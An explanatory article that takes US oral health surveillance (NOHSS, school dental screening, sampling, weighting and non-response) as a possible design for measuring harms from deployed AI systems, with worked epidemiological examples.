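# Oral health surveillance as a design for tracking harms from deployed AI systems

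## What is public health surveillance, and why compare AI harms with tooth decay?

Public health surveillance is the ongoing, systematic collection, analysis and use of data on health outcomes in a population to guide action. Health departments use it to learn how common a disease is, who has it, and whether it is becoming more or less common. The United States has had such a system for teeth since 2001, the National Oral Health Surveillance System (NOHSS). Through it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes figures on tooth decay, dental care and water fluoridation state by state.

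No comparable system exists for the harms that AI systems cause once people are using them, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, voice-cloning fraud, or self-driving car collisions. Several public catalogues record AI incidents, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catalogue cannot measure risk without data on how widely the systems are used and what share of incidents is reported. The dental system is one possible model for tracking these harms, though a less obvious one than the systems that track epidemics or air crashes.

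### Surveillance, research, inspection and investigation

In public health, surveillance means watching a problem in a population rather than watching people. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course in epidemiology, describes it as "continued watchfulness over health-related problems". *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, by Hall, Correa and colleagues, gives CDC's formal definition, which covers the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data". The definition also requires that the results reach the people who need them and have some link to prevention. CDC staff reviewed this definition after a consultation in 2009 and decided not to change it. A system counts as surveillance because of its purpose, so a national census is not surveillance, even though it collects excellent data on a population and surveillance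 systems often use its counts.

Surveillance also differs from research in its purpose. Research seeks knowledge that holds generally, while surveillance aims to identify and control a particular problem or improve a particular programme. The two often share data, but the distinction had large practical effects in dentistry. *Development and Status of the National Oral Health Surveillance System* (Malvitz, Barker and Phipps, 2009) describes older national surveys in which dentists examined people under complex sampling plans and took several measurements of every tooth. The results were often published years after the examinations. Researchers had developed these methods for epidemiological studies, but the dental community expected to use them for planning programmes as well. The methods were so expensive that most states had no figures of their own. States now get figures from a much less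 detailed screening, which takes about a minute per child and records disease for the child and not for each tooth. The Association of State and Territorial Dental Directors (ASTDD, 2020) describes this screening as a tool for surveillance that is unsuited to testing hypotheses.

Public health surveillance starts with the people who were harmed, while inspection starts with a product and checks whether it meets a standard. CDC's textbook *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice* describes surveillance of injuries from consumer products. In a sample of 100 hospital emergency departments, coordinators reviewed each day's records, picked out every injury that involved a consumer product, and assigned it one of about 900 product codes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could use these records to estimate national totals without first suspecting a particular product. Testing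 an AI model before release is a form of inspection. It can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to a set of test questions, but not how many people received such answers last year.

An accident investigation explains why one event happened. On March 27, 2007, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing after a child eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, died of complications from a severe but preventable dental disease. An inquiry into that death could establish what had gone wrong for one family, but not how many other children had untreated decay. On that question, three state representatives brought estimates from their states' screening surveys. Malvitz and colleagues think those estimates would probably not have existed without the National Oral Health Surveillance System (NOHSS). European law on AI so far relies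 mostly on investigations. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act trigger individual investigations, and no one has a mandate to consolidate the reports.

### What surveillance requires

Malvitz and colleagues list four requirements for effective surveillance. The first is the capacity to collect, analyse and interpret data. This depends partly on having staff, though not necessarily many. The 12 states that then received CDC money for oral health infrastructure had to dedicate at least a quarter of one epidemiologist's time to it, and few other state programmes had even that much.

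The second requirement is timely dissemination to people who can act on the problem. Hall and colleagues consider rapid reporting essential for high-hazard events such as lethal infections, but often unnecessary for chronic disease, where programmes take years to have an effect. They therefore leave speed out of their definition of surveillance. The CDC textbook reproduces a rating, from one to five, of how much each quality of a surveillance system matters for different uses. Timeliness scores five for detecting outbreaks and one for planning and evaluating programmes, while representativeness scores two for outbreaks and four for planning and evaluation. A system that suits one of these uses may therefore serve the other badly, and the dental system is clearly suited to planning and evaluation.

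Third, surveillance must track specific health outcomes, not only behaviour or programme activity. Dental visits can rise while children's teeth get worse. Similarly, an AI company can accurately count the safety tests it ran or the accounts it blocked without learning whether fewer people came to harm.

The last requirement is that someone uses current data, especially trends, to decide on programmes and policies. *State-Based Oral Health Surveillance Systems* (Phipps, Kuthy and colleagues, 2013), an ASTDD document for state epidemiologists, states that a surveillance system has no value unless people use the information to prevent or control disease, and that good data collection alone does not make good surveillance. Trends matter because a single figure is hard to act on. If 17% of children have untreated decay, a health department can learn much more from also knowing that the figure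 was 25% ten years ago, provided that examiners counted the same thing both times.

### Counting cavities: the basic vocabulary

An epidemiologist must decide what to call a case before counting anything, according to CDC's *Lesson 1*. CDC's *Glossary* describes a case definition as a set of uniformly applied criteria for making that decision. The choice of criteria can change the result substantially. CDC's *Prevalence of untreated tooth decay in primary or permanent teeth* (2024) reports that 16.9% of US children aged 6 to 9 had untreated decay when examined between 2017 and March 2020. The figure rises to 50.1% in CDC's *Prevalence of tooth decay in primary or permanent teeth* (2024), which also counts fillings and permanent teeth lost to decay. England uses a different definition. Its official indicator for five-year-olds covers visible decay in the dentine, the layer beneath the enamel,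 and the *National Dental Epidemiology Programme (NDEP) for England* (2025) reports earlier decay in the enamel separately.

An indicator is a measure whose population, source and method are fixed in advance, so that results can be compared across places and years. For tooth decay in Ohio, for example, an indicator could be the percentage of third-grade students with untreated decay at a standard visual screening.

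An invented town can illustrate the remaining terms. It has 1,000 children aged 6 to 9, whose rates of tooth decay are close to the national average. In September an examiner checks all of them and finds that 500 have had decay at some time, and that 170 of those 500 have untreated decay. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time, so the prevalence of untreated decay is 170/1,000, or 17%.

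Incidence measures new cases over a period. Suppose that, of the 500 children with no history of decay, 60 develop a first cavity during the following year. The incidence proportion is then 60/500, or 12%. Epidemiologists often prefer to divide by the total time people were at risk. The 440 children who stay free of decay contribute a year each. The 60 who develop a cavity contribute about half a year each on average, since their cavities appear throughout the year. The total is 470 child-years, so the incidence rate is 60/470, or about 12.8 new cases per 100 child-years.

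Those 470 child-years are the exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. CDC's glossary defines exposure slightly differently, as contact with a cause of disease or possession of a characteristic that affects it. The opportunity sense is more useful for AI, and Mengesha and colleagues adopt it. Exposure might be the number of users, conversations, or miles driven.

Now suppose that the town has no examiner and depends on local dentists to send in a form for each child's first cavity. They send 15. The reporting rate, meaning the share of real events that reach the system doing the counting, is 15/60, or 25%. (Epidemiologists call the corresponding property of a surveillance system its sensitivity.) The count that arrives at the town hall is the product of three quantities:

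reported cases = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

15 ≈ 470 × 0.128 × 0.25

If next year's count is 30, the town may have twice as many children at risk, each child's risk may have doubled, or the dentists may be reporting twice as large a share of cases. The count alone can't show which of these happened. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both identify the same three factors behind the number of AI incidents on record. For AI, the number at risk is often a guess, and the level of risk and the reporting rate are usually unknown. Low reporting rates are also common in public health. According to the CDC textbook, surveillance may detect only a limited proportion of cases for most health problems.

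The prevalence of untreated decay, meaning the share of children who have it, falls when fewer children develop cavities, but also when more of them get fillings. It therefore measures disease and access to dentists together. This is useful to a health department responsible for both, but it makes the cause of a change harder to identify.

### What NOHSS monitors

CDC says the purpose of NOHSS is to track the "incidence of oral diseases", the use of dental care, and the fluoridation of public water supplies. (For tooth decay, the indicator measures prevalence, not incidence.) In 1999 the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), which recommends what states should track, approved seven indicators for the system. Three concern adults: a recent dental visit, a recent cleaning, and the loss of all teeth. Three concern third-grade students: any decay, treated or untreated; untreated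 decay; and dental sealants, which are protective coatings on the molars. The seventh is the percentage of people on public water supplies whose water has the optimal amount of fluoride. States collect the children's figures through a standard screening, while the adult figures come from a telephone survey and the fluoridation figure from water systems' records. CSTE has since widened the list, but it still covers outcomes, care and prevention. Ohio's recent results show why this mixture is useful. The Ohio Dental Association's *The State of Children's Oral Health in Ohio* reports that between the surveys of 2017–18 and 2023–24, the share of the state's third-graders with a dental visit in the past year fell from 84% to 80%, while untreated decay went from 20% to 19%. Differences this small may mean little, but anyone who had looked only at visits would have expected decay to rise.

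### Why tooth decay?

Researchers on AI harms have already borrowed from other branches of public health. Abraham and colleagues model the course of an AI harm on the phases of an epidemic, from rare occurrence through rapid expansion to a stable background level. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) draws on the study of air pollution and distinguishes personal exposure, such as consulting a chatbot, from ambient exposure, such as having an insurance claim decided by an algorithm. A third comparison is with tooth decay, a common chronic condition that rarely makes the news.

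Phipps and colleagues summarise CDC's criteria for putting a condition under surveillance: it should affect many people, consume large resources, be largely preventable, and matter to public health. Tooth decay easily meets these criteria. Half of young children have had it, Americans spent $83.1 billion on dental services in 2010, and fluoride and sealants prevent much of it.

The first criterion is partly circular for AI harms, since without surveillance nobody knows how many people they affect. But the opportunity for harm is widespread. Parikh and colleagues cite a national survey in which 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and people who never use a chatbot still encounter AI through insurers, hospitals and news feeds. Prevention seems possible because exposure to AI depends on individual choices and institutions, both of which can change. However,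 the effect of particular safeguards on AI harms is much less certain than the effect of fluoride on tooth decay.

Most decay is also undramatic. A child's cavity does not usually appear in the news, so a surveillance system based on press reports would mainly record deaths. Public databases of AI incidents also draw largely on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues find that they over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. If much of the harm from AI consists of small things, such as mediocre medical advice or growing dependence on a companion chatbot, then a method designed to find ordinary cases is attractive.

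Both problems are also unevenly distributed, so national averages hide differences between groups. In CDC's figures, untreated decay affects 26.3% of children aged 6 to 9 in families below the federal poverty level and 10.0% of those in families with at least twice that income. AI use, by contrast, is more common among adults with more education. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Use for health purposes was highest among Black adults, at 30%, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults, although these samples were small. These figures don't establish who suffers the most harm, but they suggest that any indicator of AI harm would need a breakdown by group from the start.

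Dentistry and AI are most alike in how their institutions are organised. Dental care is spread across many separate practices, and in 2009 Malvitz and colleagues observed that dentistry had no widely used record system comparable to death certificates or to the diagnosis codes on hospital and insurance records. Health departments therefore had no existing set of dental records to add up. AI harms likewise arise across many developers, which build the models, and many deployers, which put them into products, and these organisations share no common record. Without waiting for dentists to agree on a record system, the founders of NOHSS chose a few things worth tracking, took what data they could from existing surveys and water records, and had the states examine children's mouths for the rest. This is the strongest reason to take the comparison seriously, because it means that surveillance can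 work without a common record system.

AI harms differ from tooth decay in speed, spread and visibility. Decay develops slowly enough that a survey every five years is adequate, but a company can change an AI system overnight. Decay also does not spread through a population like an infection, while exposure to AI passes through social networks, and a single model update can alter it for millions of people at once. An examiner can see a cavity without knowing what caused it, but many AI harms leave nothing to see, or leave an injury whose connection with AI is disputed.

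A general resemblance between the two problems is therefore only weak evidence that the dental design would work for AI. Each part of the design needs to be tested separately, by asking what conditions make it work in dentistry and whether they hold for AI. School screening, for instance, works because nearly all eight-year-olds go to school, a cavity stays in the tooth until someone treats it, and a trained person can recognise one in about a minute. Screening people for harm from chatbots would require a substitute for each of these conditions.

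## How does the oral health system produce comparable figures from every state?

For state use, NOHSS replaced the costly research examinations with a short list of simple measures and one agreed method for taking each, and much of the work was deciding what to leave out.

### From 72 measures to seven

The adult measures came first. Malvitz and colleagues trace them to 1992, when ASTDD began to standardise the dental questions that a few states had added to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey of adults. By 1994 the survey's coordinators had approved an optional set of four questions. Forty-eight states used some or all of them between 1995 and 1998, and the coordinators then accepted a three-question version for the 1999 core questionnaire.

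Nothing similar existed for children. In 1997 ASTDD and CDC began a joint programme, and Ohio's state dental director led a project within it to find a cheap way of examining children, with advice from 30 experts. Phipps (2017) recounts in *The New & Improved Children's Basic Screening Survey* that the experts designed two examinations, an Advanced Screening Survey and a Basic Screening Survey. ASTDD adopted the basic one.

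A separate work group started in September 1998 to decide what the national system should track. It began with 72 measures, reduced them to a "minimal list", and within nine months had cut that list to seven. Each of the seven related to an objective in Healthy People 2010, the federal government's health goals for the decade.

CSTE approved the seven indicators in 1999, although some members worried that states with small dental programmes could not collect and analyse the children's data. The NOHSS website opened on January 23, 2001, with adult and fluoridation figures for all states, and the children's figures were added later.

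Some accounts count nine original indicators. Phipps and colleagues, for example, include two that CSTE had approved in 1998: new cases of mouth and throat cancer, and deaths from it. Cancer registries and death records already supplied those figures.

In 2012 CSTE approved 12 new or revised indicators and three more for further development. The new list extended the decay measures to kindergarten and Head Start, a federal preschool programme for low-income families, and added untreated decay in vulnerable older adults. It also covered the need for dental treatment, dental visits by adults with diabetes, care for children on public insurance, and dental services at school health centres. CSTE revised the list again in 2015, according to ASTDD's *Data and Oral Health Surveillance*. By 2020 it had grown to 36 indicators, according to ASTDD's *State Surveillance Data Reference Guide*.

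The list also depends on other people's surveys. In 2012 the telephone survey dropped its question on teeth cleaning, so states lost their source for one of the original seven indicators. CSTE kept teeth cleaning on its list, but the indicator now relies on a survey of women who have recently given birth.

The table below shows the main indicators, with the sources and intervals that Phipps and colleagues described in 2013.

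| Indicator | Population | Source | Who collects the data | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any decay, untreated decay, sealants, need for treatment | Third-grade students; in some states also kindergarten and Head Start children | School screening (Basic Screening Survey) | State health departments | At least every five years (recommended) |
| Dental visit in the past year; tooth loss | Adults; people aged 65 and over for tooth loss | Telephone survey | States, with CDC | Every two years |
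| Dental visit in the past year | Children aged 1 to 17 | National Survey of Children's Health, answered by parents | CDC | About every four years |
| Preventive care, treatment and sealants received | Children enrolled in Medicaid | Medicaid records | State Medicaid agencies | Yearly |
| New cases of mouth and throat cancer, and deaths | Whole population | Cancer registries and death records | State registries, with federal agencies | Yearly |
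| Optimally fluoridated water | People on community water systems | Water Fluoridation Reporting System | States, with CDC | State updates daily to yearly; CDC report every two years |

Readers can compare states within a row because every state's figure comes from the same source, but comparing different rows is risky even where the names match. For example, the school screening measures how many children have a dental sealant, while the Medicaid records count children who had one placed. A state where dentists sealed most children's molars several years ago could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

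### The Basic Screening Survey, step by step

The school screening is the only source in the table that requires states to send people to look at teeth. A state health department starts with a list of schools from the state's education department. NOHSS accepts only probability samples, in which every child has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The 2008 revision of the survey manual, ASTDD's *Basic Screening Surveys* (1999), advises planners to get help with sampling.

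States choose schools first. Choosing children at random from the whole state would also meet the requirement, but screeners would have to visit a different school for almost every child. ASTDD recommends sorting the list of schools by the percentage of pupils in the National School Lunch Program, a rough measure of poverty, and taking schools at regular intervals down the list. The sample then includes poor and rich schools in roughly the right proportions.

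Many states also have to deal with large differences in school size. One solution is to give larger schools a greater chance of selection and then screen the same number of children in each. Suppose that a state plans to screen 30 children per school, and that one school has 1,000 eligible pupils and another has 150. If a school's chance of selection is *k* times its number of pupils, each child's chance is:

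large school: 1,000*k* × 30/1,000 = 30*k*

small school: 150*k* × 30/150 = 30*k*

The two effects cancel, so every child has the same chance of being selected. Alternatively, a state can give all schools an equal chance and screen the whole grade at each one it selects. When a school refuses to take part, the state replaces it with one from the same part of the sorted list, so that the pupils are similar.

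Parents must also agree, unless the state already requires dental screening for school admission. Passive consent lets screeners see every child whose parents have not refused, while positive consent limits them to children whose parents have given permission. ASTDD and CDC prefer passive consent because positive consent lowers participation, but schools and education departments decide which to use. States that follow the same manual can therefore screen rather different shares of their children.

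CDC's *Oral Health Basic Screening Survey for Children* (2020), a filing to the federal government, describes the examination. A screener usually spends one day at a school and records each child's treated decay, untreated decay, sealants on the permanent molars, and how urgently the child needs a dentist. The screener uses a light and a disposable mirror or tongue blade. Parents receive the results, and the screener also tells the school if a child needs urgent care.

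The most important rule is the threshold for untreated decay. Decay begins when enamel loses minerals and changes colour while its surface stays intact. England's survey reports this early stage separately, but ASTDD tells screeners to ignore it. They record decay only when they can see that the enamel has broken down and left a hole, so white spots and stained grooves don't count. Screeners also may not probe a suspicious tooth with a dental explorer, a pointed metal instrument. If they are still unsure, they follow the rule "when in doubt, be conservative" and record no decay.

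ASTDD also decides in advance how screeners should record many ambiguous cases. If only the root of a tooth remains, the screener assumes that decay destroyed the rest and records untreated decay. A broken filling with no new decay around it counts as treated decay, and a chipped tooth without a cavity counts as sound. A baby tooth that has a cavity but is about to fall out counts as untreated decay, although the child does not urgently need a dentist.

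One of these decisions became harder when dentists began using silver diamine fluoride, which stops some cavities from growing and leaves the damaged area dark and hard. Screeners can't judge hardness by sight, so since 2017 Phipps and ASTDD have let states record such teeth separately as "potentially arrested decay". To calculate the NOHSS indicator, however, states must include these children in the untreated group, because the national examination survey classifies the teeth that way. A child whose dentist has stopped every cavity may therefore still count as having untreated decay. This is clinically odd, but it keeps the figures comparable with earlier years and with the national survey. The effect is probably small so far, because only 2% of American Indian and Alaska Native children aged 6 to 9 in federal and tribal health programmes had arrested decay in 2016–17.

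States can also collect more detail in other ways. Some count each child's decayed teeth, but for NOHSS any count above zero becomes a "yes". This lets a state investigate its own questions and still report a figure that is comparable with those from other states.

### Training people who are not dentists

Most states employ dental hygienists as screeners, but school nurses and other health workers can also do the job, which matters in states with few public health dentists. ASTDD recommends that screeners receive two to three hours of teaching, then two to three hours of practice on about 20 children of the right age.

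During the practice session, trainees sit at numbered stations, far enough apart that they cannot hear one another. Each child carries a score sheet from station to station, and a recorder writes down each trainee's decision without letting the next trainee see it. The organisers keep back any child on whom the trainees disagreed, and the group then reviews these cases together and decides which answer best fits the written criteria.

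Training ends when the trainees agree on the "vast majority" of children. That standard would be easy to meet if almost all the children had healthy teeth, since trainees could record "no decay" every time. ASTDD therefore advises organisers to have a dentist or hygienist choose the children for the practice session beforehand, to include a variety of conditions. Without this step, trainees may need to see as many as 50 children.

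### Weights and margins of error

After the screening, the state gives each child a weight, which is the inverse of the child's chance of selection. A child with a 1 in 40 chance represents 40 children. Statisticians then adjust the weights to account for children who did not take part. If few children from poor schools returned their forms, for instance, statisticians can give more weight to those who did. The adjustment can't help if the missing children differ from the others in ways the state has not recorded.

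The state must also calculate how far its estimate might be from the true figure because of chance in the sampling. Suppose that it screens 3,000 children and finds untreated decay in 20% of them. Children at one school tend to resemble one another, since they often share a neighbourhood and a level of income. Thirty children from one school therefore provide less information than 30 children from 30 schools. The design effect measures this loss. A design effect of 2 means that the variance of the estimate is twice what it would be if the state had drawn 3,000 children individually at random. The 95% confidence interval is then:

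standard error = √(design effect × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80/3,000) ≈ 0.0103

interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.20 ± 0.02

The interval runs from about 18% to 22%. If the state repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true figure. A state that ignored the design effect would get 18.6% to 21.4%, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

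These margins limit what the system can detect. If a second state with the same sample size and design effect reported 22%, the difference between the two would be 2 percentage points, give or take 2.9. The first state's children might have less decay, or the difference might be due to chance. Sample sizes also ranged from 360 to 10,404 children across states in the most recent third-grade surveys that CDC had in 2020. With 20% decay and a design effect of 2, the smallest sample would give an interval of about 14% to 26%, and the largest about 19% to 21%.

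### ASTDD's review and publication by CDC

States submit their results voluntarily, although those with CDC grants for oral health had to complete at least one third-grade survey during the five-year grant period. As CDC described the process in 2020, ASTDD emailed every state once a year to ask for its results. It received statewide figures, not records of individual children, and checked them against four main criteria:

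- The children came from a representative probability sample of the whole state.
- The state had weighted the data for the sampling scheme and for children who did not take part.
- The confidence intervals allowed for the way the state had selected schools.
- The screeners had used the manual's definitions of decay and sealants.

ASTDD sent CDC only the data that met these criteria. The standard has become stricter since 2008, when ASTDD only encouraged states to adjust for children who did not take part. If a state supplied both an adjusted and an unadjusted estimate, CDC's website shows the adjusted one, according to its *Child Indicators*. CDC also published each survey's response rate and a short description of its method, so users could judge how far to trust a comparison.

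This review covers methods, so a poor screener could go undetected. The reviewers don't see the children or their individual records, so they rely on the state's training. They also aren't entirely independent. ASTDD is an association of the officials whose programmes run the surveys, and in 2020 the same two ASTDD specialists advised states on their surveys and verified the results. This probably makes the surveys more uniform, since the people who know the criteria best help design the surveys, but it is weaker than an outside audit.

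### Do screeners find what dentists find?

*Validity of 2 Methods for Assessing Oral Health-Status of Populations* (Beltran 1997) reports the main test of visual screening. Over eight days in April 1994, a hygienist and a nurse separately screened 632 schoolchildren aged 5 to 12 in Monticello, Georgia. A dentist then examined the children by sight and touch to provide the standard for comparison.

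The study measured sensitivity, here the share of children with decay whom the screener identified, and specificity, the share of children without decay whom the screener cleared. It also measured predictive values, the shares of the screener's "yes" and "no" answers that were right. For decay and the need for treatment, all of these exceeded 90%, and the nurse did about as well as the hygienist. Both missed sealants, injuries to the front teeth, and fluorosis (marks on the enamel from too much fluoride) more often. Missing sealants is a concern because they are one of the original indicators and some are transparent. ASTDD now lets screeners with dental training feel gently for sealants with a toothpick or a similar instrument.

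Accuracy above 90% can still shift a statewide figure noticeably. Suppose that 20% of children truly have untreated decay, and that screeners have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, values consistent with the results from Georgia. The survey would then find:

0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 18% + 4% = 22%

The error of 2 points is as large as the sampling margin in the earlier example, and the published confidence interval does not account for it. But if screeners in every state make the same kinds of mistakes, the figures all shift in the same direction by similar amounts, and comparisons between states remain fairly accurate. The training concentrates on consistency between screeners because it matters more for these comparisons than perfect agreement with a dentist.

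The usual measure of consistency is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which two examiners agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two examiners see the same 100 children and each finds decay in 20. They agree on 16 children with decay and 76 without, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. If each had assigned the 20 diagnoses at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the children, which is *p*ₑ. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

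In Georgia, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, but these values compare each screener's findings with the same screener's repeat findings. They show that the hygienist and the nurse were each consistent, but not that their findings were correct. A pilot for Chile's national health survey illustrates the difference. *Validity of the self-reported number of teeth in Chilean adults* reports a kappa of 0.75 for agreement between nurses, which counts as "substantial" on a common scale, but the nurses detected only 70% of the missing teeth and fillings that a dentist found.

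A smaller American study is less encouraging than the one in Georgia. *Validity of Oral Health Screening in Field Conditions* (Thompson and Boyer, 2006) compared two hygienists with a dentist on 126 children from kindergarten to second grade. None of the three had more than minimal training in survey methods. The hygienists' sensitivity was 61%, their specificity was 96% and kappa was 0.6. In baby teeth, they were better at finding large cavities than small ones.

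These figures are for individual teeth, but the Basic Screening Survey classifies the whole child. A child with three decayed teeth counts as a case if the screener notices any one of them. If each cavity had an independent 61% chance of detection, the screener would identify that child 94% of the time (1 − 0.39³). Mistakes on healthy teeth accumulate in the same way. With an independent 4% error rate per tooth, more than half of all children with 20 sound teeth would wrongly count as having decay. Real errors cluster in the teeth and children that are hard to judge, so they are not independent, but the calculation shows why ASTDD wants screeners to record nothing when in doubt.

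The evidence for the screening is good but narrow, because it comes largely from one hygienist and one nurse in one town, whom the researchers had trained and calibrated. Results from hygienists with less training suggest that the method needs its training sessions to work well, although the different units of measurement prevent a direct comparison.

### Cheap state surveys, detailed national ones

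National figures on decay still come from the older, more detailed examinations in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which CDC runs. NHANES produces no state estimates. The Basic Screening Survey's school screenings provide those, but they don't produce a national estimate, and states carry them out in different years.

The two kinds of survey also differ in what they measure. Griffin, Griffin and colleagues explain in *Estimating prevalence and severity of caries in the mixed dentition* that examining every tooth shows both how many children have decay and how severe it is. In the simpler approach, the examiner can stop at the first decayed tooth, and researchers have validated it only for counting children with decay. A state that relies on the simplest version of the screening can't tell a child with one cavity from a child with eight. If a programme reduced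 the average number of cavities per child but few children became free of decay, the state's indicator would barely change.

National surveys can also help improve the cheaper method. Griffin and colleagues used NHANES records of children aged 8 to 12 to test a compromise in which examiners check only the 12 teeth at highest risk. Because the survey was detailed, they could compare this shortcut with a full examination without new school visits. AI harms might be tracked in a similar way, with a simple measure that many countries or companies could afford and a smaller, more careful study to check what it misses.

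Comparing a state with the nation still requires care because their figures cover different groups of children. The national survey covers children aged 6 to 9, while the state screening covers third-grade students, who are mostly at the older end of that range and have had more time to develop cavities. The mismatch is greater for younger children. The national objective covers all children aged 3 to 5, but the corresponding state indicator covers only those in Head Start, whose families mostly have low incomes. A state could look worse than the country on this measure just because it examined poorer children.

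### Asking parents instead of examining children

A questionnaire would be cheaper than any examination, and the Georgia study tested one on the same children. Beltran found that a third of the parents and guardians who responded did not know whether their child needed fillings (the questionnaire's measure of untreated decay) or had received sealants. Their answers were about as accurate as the screening only for existing fillings. Parents usually know about a filling, but a cavity at the back of the mouth may cause no pain for months.

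When so many parents don't know, the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats their responses. Suppose that 300 parents reply, of whom 30 say that their child has untreated decay, 170 say no, and 100 don't know. The prevalence is 15% among children whose parents said yes or no. Among all 300 children it could be from 10% to 43%, even if every yes or no is correct. Interviewing more parents would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them knew the answer.

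The wording of the question matters as well. In 2011–12 the National Survey of Children's Health asked parents whether their child had had "a toothache, decayed teeth, or unfilled cavities" in the past 12 months. In 2016 it asked about "frequent or chronic difficulty" with several problems, including decayed teeth or cavities. The parent of a child who had one cavity filled last spring would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second. A school screening today would record the same child as having treated decay and no untreated decay. All three results would be correct, but a health department that put them on one chart would see a change in children's teeth that had not happened.

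Even dentists' examinations don't guarantee comparable figures. Head Start programmes use them to report each year how many of their children need dental treatment, but Phipps and colleagues note that these figures follow no standard definition and depend on each dentist's opinion. Nurses with a penlight and a written rule may therefore provide a better comparison between two states than dentists who each use their own judgement.

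## How complete, current and durable has the oral health system been?

A common method gives a national picture only if most states use it, repeat it and publish the results. How well NOHSS has met these conditions depends mainly on where each figure comes from.

The adult figures have been the most complete. Malvitz and colleagues report that every state had data on the three adult indicators for 1999, 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2008, when the dental questions were part of the telephone survey's core questionnaire. In 2000 and 2001 the questions were optional, and few states asked them. The fluoridation database also had information on every state, because CDC built it on one that the Environmental Protection Agency already kept. But only 36 states let the public see their entries.

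States had to carry out new examinations to produce the children's figures, and by 2009 only 35 states had supplied any. Two epidemiologists, paid by CDC through its agreement with ASTDD, had helped 25 of those states with their methods. Malvitz and colleagues suggest that some of the missing states had long used their own methods and did not adopt the standard indicators, while others had too few staff in their dental programmes or too little expertise in epidemiology.

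### Old figures from different years

Many of the figures on children were already old when CDC displayed them. When Malvitz and colleagues described the system in 2009, the oldest figures came from the 1998–99 school year and the newest from 2005–06, with a median of 2002–03. The third-graders surveyed in the median year were about 15 by then.

States also did not coordinate their survey years. Malvitz and colleagues expected that no state would survey its children more often than every five years, and that the website would never show more than six to nine states for the same year. Comparing two states therefore often means comparing different years. If untreated decay were equally common in two states and falling by half a percentage point a year in both, the one that surveyed in 1998–99 would appear 3.5 points worse than the one that surveyed in 2005–06. That gap is larger than the margin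 of error of about 2.9 points for a difference between two surveys of 3,000 children each.

Trends also take longer to detect when surveys are far apart. If decay in one state fell by half a point a year, it would fall by 2.5 points between surveys five years apart, which is still within the margin of error. The state would probably need a third survey, ten years after the first, to be confident that anything had changed.

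In a policy statement that ASTDD revised in 2022, Phipps and colleagues report that 30 states (59%, counting the District of Columbia as a state) had both a written surveillance plan and publicly available data in 2020–21. Another four were working towards this. About two-fifths of states therefore lacked a written plan, public data or both, two decades after NOHSS began. The 2020–21 count is harder to compare with the earlier figures. It comes from the states' own reports and covers their oral health surveillance as a whole, so it does not mean that fewer states were screening third-graders than in 2009.

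The federal government has also had trouble measuring how many states have an oral health surveillance system. Raising that number is one of its health goals for 2030, but when ASTDD revised its statement the goal was still "developmental", meaning the government had no reliable baseline from which to measure progress.

Some states have continued to survey their children, as Ohio did in 2023–24. CDC updates the NOHSS figures as new data become available, according to *Oral Health Data*, the CDC website that now carries them. The figures therefore have no fixed publication date, and a state's old figure can stay on the site without anyone having missed a deadline.

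### The children who do not take part

A state's survey results can be misleading if many of the selected children don't take part, even if the state chose its schools perfectly. In the surveys available in 2009, response rates ranged from 32% to 99%, with a median of 64%.

Suppose that 64% of children take part and 20% of them have untreated decay, but that 30% of the other children do. The true prevalence is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

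true prevalence = 0.64 × 20% + 0.36 × 30% = 12.8% + 10.8% = 23.6%

The survey estimate would be 20%, which is 3.6 points too low. The interval of about 18% to 22% from the earlier example of 3,000 children would not include the true figure.

In general, the error is the share of children missing multiplied by the difference in decay between the missing children and the participants:

error = (1 − response rate) × (prevalence among missing children − prevalence among participants)

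The number of children screened does not appear in this formula. If the state screened 12,000 children instead of 3,000, the sampling margin would halve to about 1 point, but the error from non-response would still be 3.6 points.

Statistical weighting can remove part of the error. Suppose half of a state's children attend poor schools and half attend richer ones, and the state selects 500 children from each group. In the poor schools, 48% take part, and 30% of those children have untreated decay. In the richer schools, 80% take part, and 12% have it. The screeners see 640 children and find decay in 120 of them, or 18.8%. Giving each type of school a weight of one half raises the estimate to 21%.

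That estimate is right only if the participants resemble the schoolmates missing from the survey. If 36% of the missing children in the poor schools had untreated decay, the true figure for the state would be 22.6%, and weighting would have removed only about 60% of the error. The state can't calculate the remaining error from its survey because nobody has examined those children.

The missing children could instead have healthier teeth than the participants, because parents whose child already sees a dentist may not bother to return a consent form. A state could check this by following up a small random sample of families that did not respond and persuading most of them to take part.

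Errors of this kind probably distort comparisons between states more than the shared mistakes of similarly trained screeners do, because response rates of 32% and 99% make equal errors unlikely. Suppose that 24% of children in each of two states have untreated decay, and that in both states the prevalence is 10 percentage points higher among children who were not examined than among those who were. A state with 99% participation would report 23.9%, and one with 32% would report 17.2%, so the second would look much healthier only because it had examined a smaller share of its children.

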